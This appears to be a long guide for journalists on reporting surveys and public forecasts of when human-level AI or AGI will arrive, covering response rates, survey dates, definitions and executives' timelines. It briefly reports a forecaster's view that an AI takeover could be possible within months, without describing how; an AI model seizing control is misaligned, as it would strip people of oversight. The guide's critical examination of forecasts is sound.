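A 15% response rate is neither unusually high nor unusually low for a survey of AI researchers. The 2016 ESPAI got 22% and the 2022 round got 17%, and the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

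The UCL survey, in which 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, had more respondents than ESPAI but a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues sent it to 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started it and 5,318 completed it. The team kept the 4,260 completed surveys with a "yes" on the consent form. They report a response rate of 7.6%, the number who started divided by the number invited. AI Impacts divides the 4,260 by the number invited to get 4%, and compares this with 15% for its own survey, ESPAI. But the 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question. Of the people invited, 14% finished ESPAI and 5% finished the UCL survey, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

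The UCL team didn't pay respondents, sent two reminders and wrote that some self-selection was to be expected. It also defined AI researchers more broadly. It drew names from papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, so it reached social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it. That makes the survey better for some purposes, but its 4,260 answers aren't automatically more representative than 2,778. The "AI researchers" in Karanam's headline are also respondents, and an editor who asks for the word "respondents" in stories about a 5% extinction risk should also ask for it in stories about the 3% figure.

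### The objections in Scientific American

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticism of the survey soon after its results appeared. The headline goes too far, because the line below it says only that the survey "may have been biased", and nobody in the article had data showing that it was.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who expect AI to end in disaster. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes, and he said almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In the AI Impacts article, she adds that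 half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

Dietterich's point about the assumption is correct for the questions about HLMI's effects, but nobody had to assume HLMI when giving a date for it, and people could answer "never". His refusal is a bigger problem for the survey, because he stayed out on account of his opinions, and comparing citations and employers can't detect that. Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 she gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said one reason was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is.

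Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey's question about human extinction leaves out how it would happen, what the AI could do and when. He called such vague notions a smokescreen that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that different kinds of concern add up to a reason for caution. That answers the point about distraction better than the point about vagueness, and she concedes elsewhere that it isn't clear which bad outcomes respondents had in mind. Van Erven's objection, too, belongs in a story about risk, because the question that produced the 2047 date specifies what the machines must be able to do.

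Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, from its survey. She also said the respondents were probably more junior, because people who get a lot of email, as she does, ignore requests from strangers, and she had ignored her own invitation to take part.

She was right about seniority, since people with many citations were less likely to respond. But AI Impacts reported that 59% of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. Seniority made no significant difference to the dates respondents forecast either.

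The objection that the survey left out ethics researchers is harder to answer. Grace defends the choice of venues as more transparent than having the survey team decide who is an expert, which is true but doesn't explain why ethics venues weren't included. People from the four venues added in 2023 gave a date for HLMI within about three months of the one NeurIPS and ICML authors gave. But all six venues are mostly technical, so this doesn't indicate what people at FAccT would say. The omission could affect the survey's estimates of both dates and risks, and the remedy is to describe the group accurately instead of writing "the AI community".

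The article also discusses the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI are uncomfortable with its focus on existential risk. Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. She later said that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She added that it would be odd to try to reduce a bias by spending about $100,000 on paying respondents if the funders secretly wanted that bias.

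This is a good argument against the idea that the team rigged the results. It's weaker against the suspicion that funders' interests influence which questions get asked, so a story about the extinction figures should name the funders. The funding matters less for the 2047 figure, because the question has been nearly the same since 2016, the anonymized answers are public, and Adamczewski got the same year from them with his own code.

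Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful analysis, a complaint that applies to every number in the survey, and nobody asked them to back up their predictions. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They describe the respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and note that specialists have often predicted poorly in their own subjects. They also see signs of this in their own data, since the answers differ so much that most must be wrong. But they argue that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, and that people who know the technology are among the best placed to guess.

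Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, thought the survey was about as good as one could reasonably expect but warned that "being an AI researcher selects for thinking AI is promising!" Even a 100% response rate wouldn't remove this selection effect. Reporters can account for it by calling the respondents researchers and their answers guesses or estimates, and by avoiding "experts predict", which implies expertise in predicting.

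### Finding out when people answered

According to the journal paper, the survey ran from October 5 to 24, 2023, and most people were invited on October 15. AI Impacts posted the results in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them in October 2025. The PYMNTS article opens with "This month" and describes the researchers as releasing "the largest survey to date", but only the journal version was new. The article doesn't mention that the answers were two years old, so readers would naturally take 2047 as researchers' view in the autumn of 2025. The survey was also no longer the largest by then, because the UCL team had collected answers for a larger one in the summer of 2024.

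The mistake was easy to avoid, as the paper's abstract starts with "In October 2023". When an abstract has no date, the survey date is usually in the methods section, near words like "conducted", "fielded" or "open until". The date in a journal's footer is the publication date. The AI Impacts page about the 2023 survey has three dates, none of which is when the survey took place. The page was published on August 17, 2023, about two months before anybody answered, then updated on January 29, 2024, and modified on July 29, 2025. The survey dates are in the text, under "Participants".

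A delay of about two years is normal for these surveys:

| Survey | When people answered | Date of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May and June 2016 | 2017; in a journal July 2018 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly autumn 2019 | June 2022 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024; in a journal October 2025 |
| UCL | June and July 2024 | March 2026 |

Numbers can change between two versions of a paper, so it's safest to quote one version throughout. In early 2024, VentureBeat reported that all but four of the survey's 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. In the journal version, all but six did.

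A forecast given as a number of years from now goes out of date faster than one given as a calendar year. People surveyed in 2023 put HLMI 24 years away, in 2047, but a story in December 2026 that copies "in 24 years" moves the forecast to 2050.

A reporter should also check for a newer round before calling the 2023 survey the latest. In reply to AlexChalk's (2025) question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon. Once they are available, a reporter who leads with 2047 will need a reason for using the older figure.

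The first sentence of the PYMNTS article could have kept its news and its date:

> AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task will be feasible by 2047. A journal published the survey this month.

### Reporting the change from 2061 to 2047

The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Each survey went to a new set of authors, and nobody matched individuals' answers from 2022 and 2023, so the 13-year change doesn't show that the same people brought their forecasts forward. Researchers may have changed their minds, or the field may have taken in new people who expect faster progress.

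Zhang and colleagues went back to people who had taken the 2016 survey and got 49 responses they could match to the same person's earlier answers. They believed this was the first time anyone had done so for forecasts of AI progress. LEAP now does this routinely with its panel. ESPAI's change is between surveys, so the correct wording is that the date was 2060 in one survey and 2047 in the next.

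The difference between the rounds is almost certainly not due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who named a year for a 50% chance and, after trimming the most extreme answers, found that the average wait was about 12 years shorter in 2023 (95% confidence interval 8 to 17 years). The wider range of venues doesn't explain the difference, because authors from the old and new venues gave nearly the same date. Christiano pointed out that non-response is also less of a problem when comparing the two rounds, because a bias that is the same in both years mostly cancels. It wouldn't cancel if ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, had changed which researchers chose to answer.

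Reporters can accurately write that the forecasts changed after the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the change, and AI Impacts called the fourteen months between the surveys "eventful" in its announcement. But the survey didn't ask people why they chose their dates, so it is a guess to say that ChatGPT caused the change.

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Of 18 tasks compared with the 2016 answers, 15 had moved later. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving also moved later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027.

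Dates for single tasks can move later simply because time has passed. If respondents in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021, and in 2022 it still isn't, the new date has to be later. The team also kept asking about tasks that AI could arguably already do, and respondents can't easily give a past date when asked how many years something will take. Neither effect is strong evidence about how quickly AI is progressing. But the later dates do show that "experts now expect everything sooner" is wrong, and a reporter could have used the same paper to write the opposite story about the tasks.

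Nor do three points make a trend. If the 50% year had kept falling at the pace it fell between 2022 and 2023, it would have met the calendar in the autumn of 2025. A modest version is enough:

> The 50% date was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey of other researchers 14 months earlier. Forecasts for individual tasks moved by about a year on average, and some moved later.

### When events overtake the answers

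Grace and colleagues had to update their paper before it was published. They cite an April 2024 report that AI still trailed people at competition mathematics, then add in brackets that three months later an AI system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A bigger example came in November 2026. One of the tasks AI Impacts added in 2023 was to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The paper gives the 50% date for this task only in a chart, shortly after the 50% date for HLMI. VentureBeat gives the figure as 27 years, which means 2050.

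On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. The announcement came three years after the survey and 24 years before the 50% date.

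Whether this proof is the event in the survey depends on who solved the problem, and the headlines disagree. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI, while Williams's headline credits the mathematician. The most useful headline is MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). According to that article's summary of Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a person contributed a good deal, and the survey's condition about human input isn't strictly met. In September, OpenAI had also released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A writer would have to find out how much people helped with that solution before saying that AI has done what researchers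 expected by 2050.

Even if a proof did meet the condition, it wouldn't show that the 2023 forecast was bad. A 50% chance by 2050 includes some chance by 2026, and in a list of 39 tasks, a few should be achieved very early. A fair test looks at the whole list. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this for the 2016 survey after ChatGPT appeared, when AI had started writing high-school essays but couldn't yet fold laundry. It judged the forecasts as a whole "just right". That was several years ago, and somebody would have to repeat the test to know whether the verdict still holds.

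Blake noticed that any such test is difficult because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to". If a date passes and no machine has done the task, perhaps no laboratory tried. An early success can therefore show that a predicted date was too late, but the lack of a success can hardly show that it was too early, so a tally of hits and misses will tend to make the researchers look too cautious.

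The proof doesn't give a reporter a new date for HLMI either, since HLMI includes physical work. What has changed is how much the people who answered in 2023 knew, and that can go in the story next to their forecast:

The researchers answered the survey in October 2023, three years before a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of that kind without human help by about 2050.

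## Setting survey dates beside executives' and forecasters' dates

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, converted this to roughly 2028 or 2029. The ESPAI date is 2047, so a story that prints both dates makes Hassabis and the researchers in his field seem 18 or 19 years apart. Part of that gap is real disagreement. But the two dates are for different events, Hassabis gave his three years after the survey, and only the survey's date has a probability.

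A reporter who wants to print two such dates together can make the comparison fair in five steps:

1. Match the event. Find the speaker's own definition and see whether it includes physical work, how good the machine has to be, and whether it has to be on sale.

2. Match the probability. Compare the chances that two sources give for the same year, or the years they give for the same chance. If the speaker gave no probability, write that, and don't assume 50%.

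3. Match the date of the statement. Turn "in three years" into calendar years, counting from the day the person said it.

4. Match the population. An executive is one person, so compare the executive's date with the whole spread of survey answers as well as with the median.

5. Give the speaker's interests. Readers should know what the speaker stands to gain if people believe the date. This applies to campaigners too.

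Dates for AGI often can't be compared because it is unclear whether they refer to the same event. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. A month later Hassabis still put AGI two to three years off. Given only these statements, the three men may agree completely about what current systems can do.

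Written definitions also differ widely. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", while ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to do so at every task. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

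Kanchwala's article shows why the date of a statement matters. Under the heading "Others say similar things", it cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also forecast two to three years. But Amodei said this in January 2025, so his period ends in January 2028, nine months before Hassabis's begins. Kanchwala gives the date of Amodei's remark and warns that the definitions differ, but few readers will work out the gap between the two forecasts.

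### What Hassabis, Legg and the AI Futures Project forecast

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test, but his definition doesn't mention manual work or cost.

He has given many dates. He told Big Technology in early 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. The statements from 2026 are in a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), whose title means that he has gone from "three to five years" to "two to three years". In calendar years they look like this:

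| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| August 2025 | Maybe five to ten years, possibly the lower end | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

澎湃新闻 called the October forecast his most urgent so far. It is the shortest wait he has given, but the years are almost the same as in early 2025. Since June, the start of his range has moved about 8 months earlier and the end about 20 months earlier. Kanchwala adds that other outlets cite longer windows from February 2026, so the size of the change depends on which earlier statement a reporter uses for comparison.

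Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, avoids some of this confusion by dividing AGI into stages. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he said in a December 2025 interview that minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI can do everything the human mind can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

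Any headline about this needs to keep the word "minimal". Legg has also used "AGI" without that qualifier for something similar, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AGI forecasts, objected that this was a much lower bar than the one he and Legg had discussed publicly the year before.

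The third statement comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that became known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the group's new forecasts on November 10. They have two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the authors think this will likely happen in 2027.

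- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which the authors also describe as being able to automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. It also relies heavily on one new piece of evidence from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large effect by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues write that they published quickly because of the urgency and that their modeling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change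 the main conclusions.

A range of 35–65% lies on both sides of even odds, so "AI Futures Project predicts superintelligence in 2027" is wrong. Even a careful critic slipped here. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quotes the range correctly and then sums it up as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. The group does predict an automated researcher for that year, and a headline can use that:

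> AI that outdoes the best AI researchers is likely in 2027, forecasting group says

### How much of the gap comes from definition and date

Here are the forecasts next to the two surveys:

| Source | Event | When people answered | Chance and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Machines can do every task, physical work included, better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
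| LEAP | A product outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | April and May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
| Hassabis | A system has all human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028–2029, no probability |
| Legg | An AI can do the cognitive tasks that most people do | December 2025 | 50% by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

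Differences in definition and timing could explain much of the gap between Hassabis's forecast and ESPAI's. HLMI includes physical work, which may have made ESPAI respondents' dates later. They also answered in 2023, when the survey's forecast had moved by 13 years since the 2022 round, so it could have moved a long way again by now. How much either difference contributes is unknown, because nobody has asked the same people about cognitive work alone.

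LEAP is the better survey to compare with Hassabis's date, because its question leaves out physical work and its panelists answered less than six months before he spoke. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median year is 2050, so a gap remains even with physical work and most of the delay removed.

LEAP adds conditions about sale, cost and the panel's agreement. As an illustration, suppose a laboratory needed five years to meet them after it first had such a system. Hassabis's range would then correspond to 2033 or 2034 in LEAP's terms, still 16 years before the median. The delay would have to be far longer than five years for the two forecasts to agree.

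LEAP's panel disagrees even more with the AI Futures Project, whose milestone requires AI to beat top experts rather than a professional at the 90th percentile. LEAP's two medians together imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives 35–65% for the harder task more than a decade sooner. LEAP's panelists may also have changed their minds since May, given how much the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts between August and November. The only evidence of how fast the panel's views change comes from another question, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale in nine months.

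Legg's date depends most on the definition of AGI. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrives around the start of 2028, full AGI would follow between about 2031 and 2034. That is later than the 2028 or 2029 Hassabis gives for what sounds like the same thing. The two DeepMind founders may therefore differ by a few years, unless Legg has brought his dates forward since his interview, which was ten months before Hassabis spoke.

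Hassabis's forecast is within the range of researchers' opinions. In ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, about one respondent in seven gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2030. They answered in 2023, and HLMI is a harder milestone than the AGI he forecasts. Reporters can fairly write that he expects AGI much sooner than the median researcher or panelist, but "researchers reject DeepMind chief's forecast" would be false.

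A paragraph that keeps the comparison fair could read:

Hassabis, whose company sells AI, said in October that a system with all human cognitive abilities is two to three years away. He gave no probability. An expert panel surveyed in the spring about a similar milestone was more cautious. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert's middle estimate for when that would happen, if it does, was 2050.

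### LEAP's contrast with industry leaders

When the Forecasting Research Institute presented the first LEAP results in November 2025, it reported that its median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did. It summarized the leaders' view as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

That summary was too simple. The leaders' statements the institute collected included Hassabis's August 2025 estimate of about five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. The panel also gave no date for AGI. The institute had asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and finds cures for cancer on its own. An executive could expect AGI by 2029 and still think that parts of this scenario would take longer.

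The comparison on jobs had a similar problem. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The institute set this beside Amodei's statement that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's number is a middle estimate for one part of the workforce, whereas Amodei described a possible outcome for the whole workforce. The two views probably conflict, but the numbers don't measure by how much.

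Writers who covered the contrast tended to side with the panel. The Economist suggested that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing", in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, who blogs about technology and innovation. Wladawsky-Berger wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of a world like the rapid scenario. He added the word "only", and the 23% is a predicted share of panelists, not a probability.

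One of the panel's forecasts has already turned out too cautious. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030. The institute had asked about the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI released its solution to one of them in September 2026. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this doesn't discredit the panel. But a reporter who still uses the 2025 contrast to show that executives exaggerate should mention the solution.

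### Who the "experts" are in "experts say"

The first LEAP report listed 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. ESPAI's experts are people who recently published at AI conferences. Both surveys define "expert", and a reporter can include the definition in a few words.

News stories use the word "experts" more loosely. The site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) on November 19, and its sister site Nextgov republished it. The headline continues, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". Readers might imagine a survey, or at least a broad sample of AI scientists, but one of the story's sources is Sentinel, a forecasting group. Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, which is later than next year, though the phrase "as soon as" allows for that.

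The forecast that best fits "next year" came from the AI Futures Project nine days earlier and has six authors. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers people who had changed their forecasts that month. Besides the AI Futures Project, they include the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. The piece also has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

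These people differ from a survey sample in number, and they also weren't picked at random. They chose to make their views public, and reporters came to them because those views had just changed. Someone who thought in both October and November that superintelligence was decades away had no news to offer. Their views also aren't independent, since many of them were reacting to the same METR report. If its estimate is wrong, the forecasts based on it will probably be wrong too.

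In their favor, some of them work on forecasting full-time and publish their reasoning, while ESPAI respondents typically spent 16 minutes on the whole survey. That is a reason to quote them, and a reason to tell readers what they do:

> Some AI forecasters say superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year

This is only one word longer than the original, and it stops readers from taking a handful of forecasters for the whole profession.

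### The forecaster who "pushed AGI back to 2034"

A month earlier, Auton AI News had one of the same forecasters moving in the opposite direction. Voss reported on October 12, 2026, that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, had changed his median AGI estimate from 2027 to 2034. "Now he's moved it," Voss wrote, although the next sentence dates the change to January. By October, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published two further updates, and in both they had moved their forecasts earlier:

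| Date | What Kokotajlo and his colleagues published |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario set in 2027, the most likely year |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median is now mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts "slightly shorter" again |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) counts an Automated Coder as having arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It moved the date because coding agents had improved faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) published the August forecasts, in which Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Voss's headline was therefore nine months out of date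 when it appeared, and it got the direction of the change wrong.

The starting point was also wrong, because 2027 was not Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 to prevent this misunderstanding. They explained that 2027 was their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. As in the ESPAI forecast, a long tail of later years puts the median after the most likely year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, from January, correctly reported that 2027 was a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and that some of the team had longer timelines.

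The headline of the Auton story puts AGI in 2034, but in the text Voss writes that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence around 2034 and autonomous coding systems in the early 2030s. The coding date also differs from Kokotajlo's own median of late 2029, assuming both refer to the same milestone.

A search for the forecaster's latest post would have caught most of this. An accurate headline for that day was available, with the news in it:

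> "AI 2027" authors bring forecasts forward again after January delay

### Whose forecast deserves more weight

Company leaders can use systems that nobody outside their companies has seen, and they know how much of their own research AI already does. Their recent forecasts have also been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took 6 to 18 months.

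Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, reports his own forecasting mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

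Other results point the same way. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page by the campaigners against superintelligence at If Anyone Builds It, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. This spring, LEAP asked its experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

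The surveyed AI researchers did no better on mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, which Todd cites, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. OpenAI's solution came 21 months after the survey. AI Impacts has now published that round, so reporters should check it before calling 2047 the latest ESPAI date.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to contradict Todd. By September 2026 its anonymous editors had ruled on five well-known predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the editors count any missed deadline as a failure, even if the prediction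 comes true eight months later, which Todd would consider a fairly good forecast. Five predictions, chosen for the attention they drew, are also too few to establish a success rate.

If Todd's rule held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. That is a large assumption, since a rule about six-month promises may fail completely for a claim about AGI. Even so, readers can discount an executive's date heavily and still get one well before 2047.

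One reason to trust the surveys over executives' dates is that most surveyed researchers have a much smaller stake in the answer. A company that expects AGI in two years can raise money and hire more easily than one that expects it in twenty. There are also many more surveyed researchers than executives, so one person's enthusiasm can't change the result much. The researchers' record over a longer period is decent. When Asterisk checked the milestones from the 2016 survey, the researchers' predictions had been too early for six and too late for six.

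Their distance from the leading laboratories is a disadvantage, but some evidence from LEAP suggests that it matters less than one might think. The institute compared the forecasts of its groups of experts, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. People in industry did not forecast systematically faster progress than the professors. If inside knowledge were the main reason for the leaders' early dates, their employees would probably share some of it and forecast faster progress too. However, only 20 panelists worked at one of the five biggest AI companies, too few to settle the question.

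Insiders' evidence may also be narrow. Tadepalli accepts much of METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up, but he argues that it is evidence only about automating AI research. Skeptics have mostly doubted that an AI that is superhuman at research would lead to one that is superhuman at everything, which may need data from fields where it is slow to collect. The record that Todd scored has the same limit, since benchmarks and revenue exceeded the forecasts, but most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

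Policy goals need disclosing as well as financial interests. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier AI development, and an early date makes that more urgent. Neither a policy goal nor a chief executive's shareholding makes a forecast wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that even if Altman and Amodei are "quite optimistic", people should take the possibility seriously because nothing bigger could ever happen.

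Company leaders and full-time forecasters have recently predicted what AI will be able to do in the next year or two more accurately than the surveys have. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, because no AGI forecast with an agreed definition has reached its predicted date. So a reporter in December 2026 shouldn't use survey answers from 2023 to show that Hassabis is exaggerating. LEAP's answers are a better basis for doubting him, though even those predate the METR report.

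## Checking the whole story and correcting errors

A survey result passes through several people before readers see it. The researchers who ran it condense the result into an abstract, they or a press office announce it, a reporter writes a story, an editor adds a headline, and other sites rewrite the story. Most of them work from the previous version, so an early mistake can end up in all the later ones.

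The abstract of the paper behind the 2047 figure is accurate, but some omissions in news stories start there, and a reporter who works from the abstract and the charts can repeat them without misreading anything. Grace and colleagues mention machines "outperforming humans in every possible task" but not that the machines must also be cheaper. They give the total of 2,778 respondents but not the 1,714 who answered the question about HLMI. In a chart caption, they write that many milestones "moved substantially earlier" within a year, although the average shift for the 32 repeated tasks was one year.

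LEAP's first report can mislead readers in a similar way. In the abstract of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, roughly four times the current level. The current level is 4.1%, but according to a footnote, the panelists had seen an older estimate of 2%. As far as they knew, they were predicting a ninefold increase, and nobody knows what they would have answered if they had seen 4.1%.

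Other errors come from rewriting. In a survey that ended in February 2026, the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reported it that way. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* changed it to "61% of economists expect" such progress. As with ESPAI's average curve, an average probability doesn't show how many people expect the event.

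### Studies of press releases and headlines

Researchers have measured how such errors spread in health and general news, but not in stories about AI surveys. The best-known study is by Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the corresponding journal papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

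| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories, if the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some subjects may tempt press officers and reporters alike to exaggerate. And because the study used the paper as its standard of accuracy, it couldn't detect an overstatement in the paper itself.

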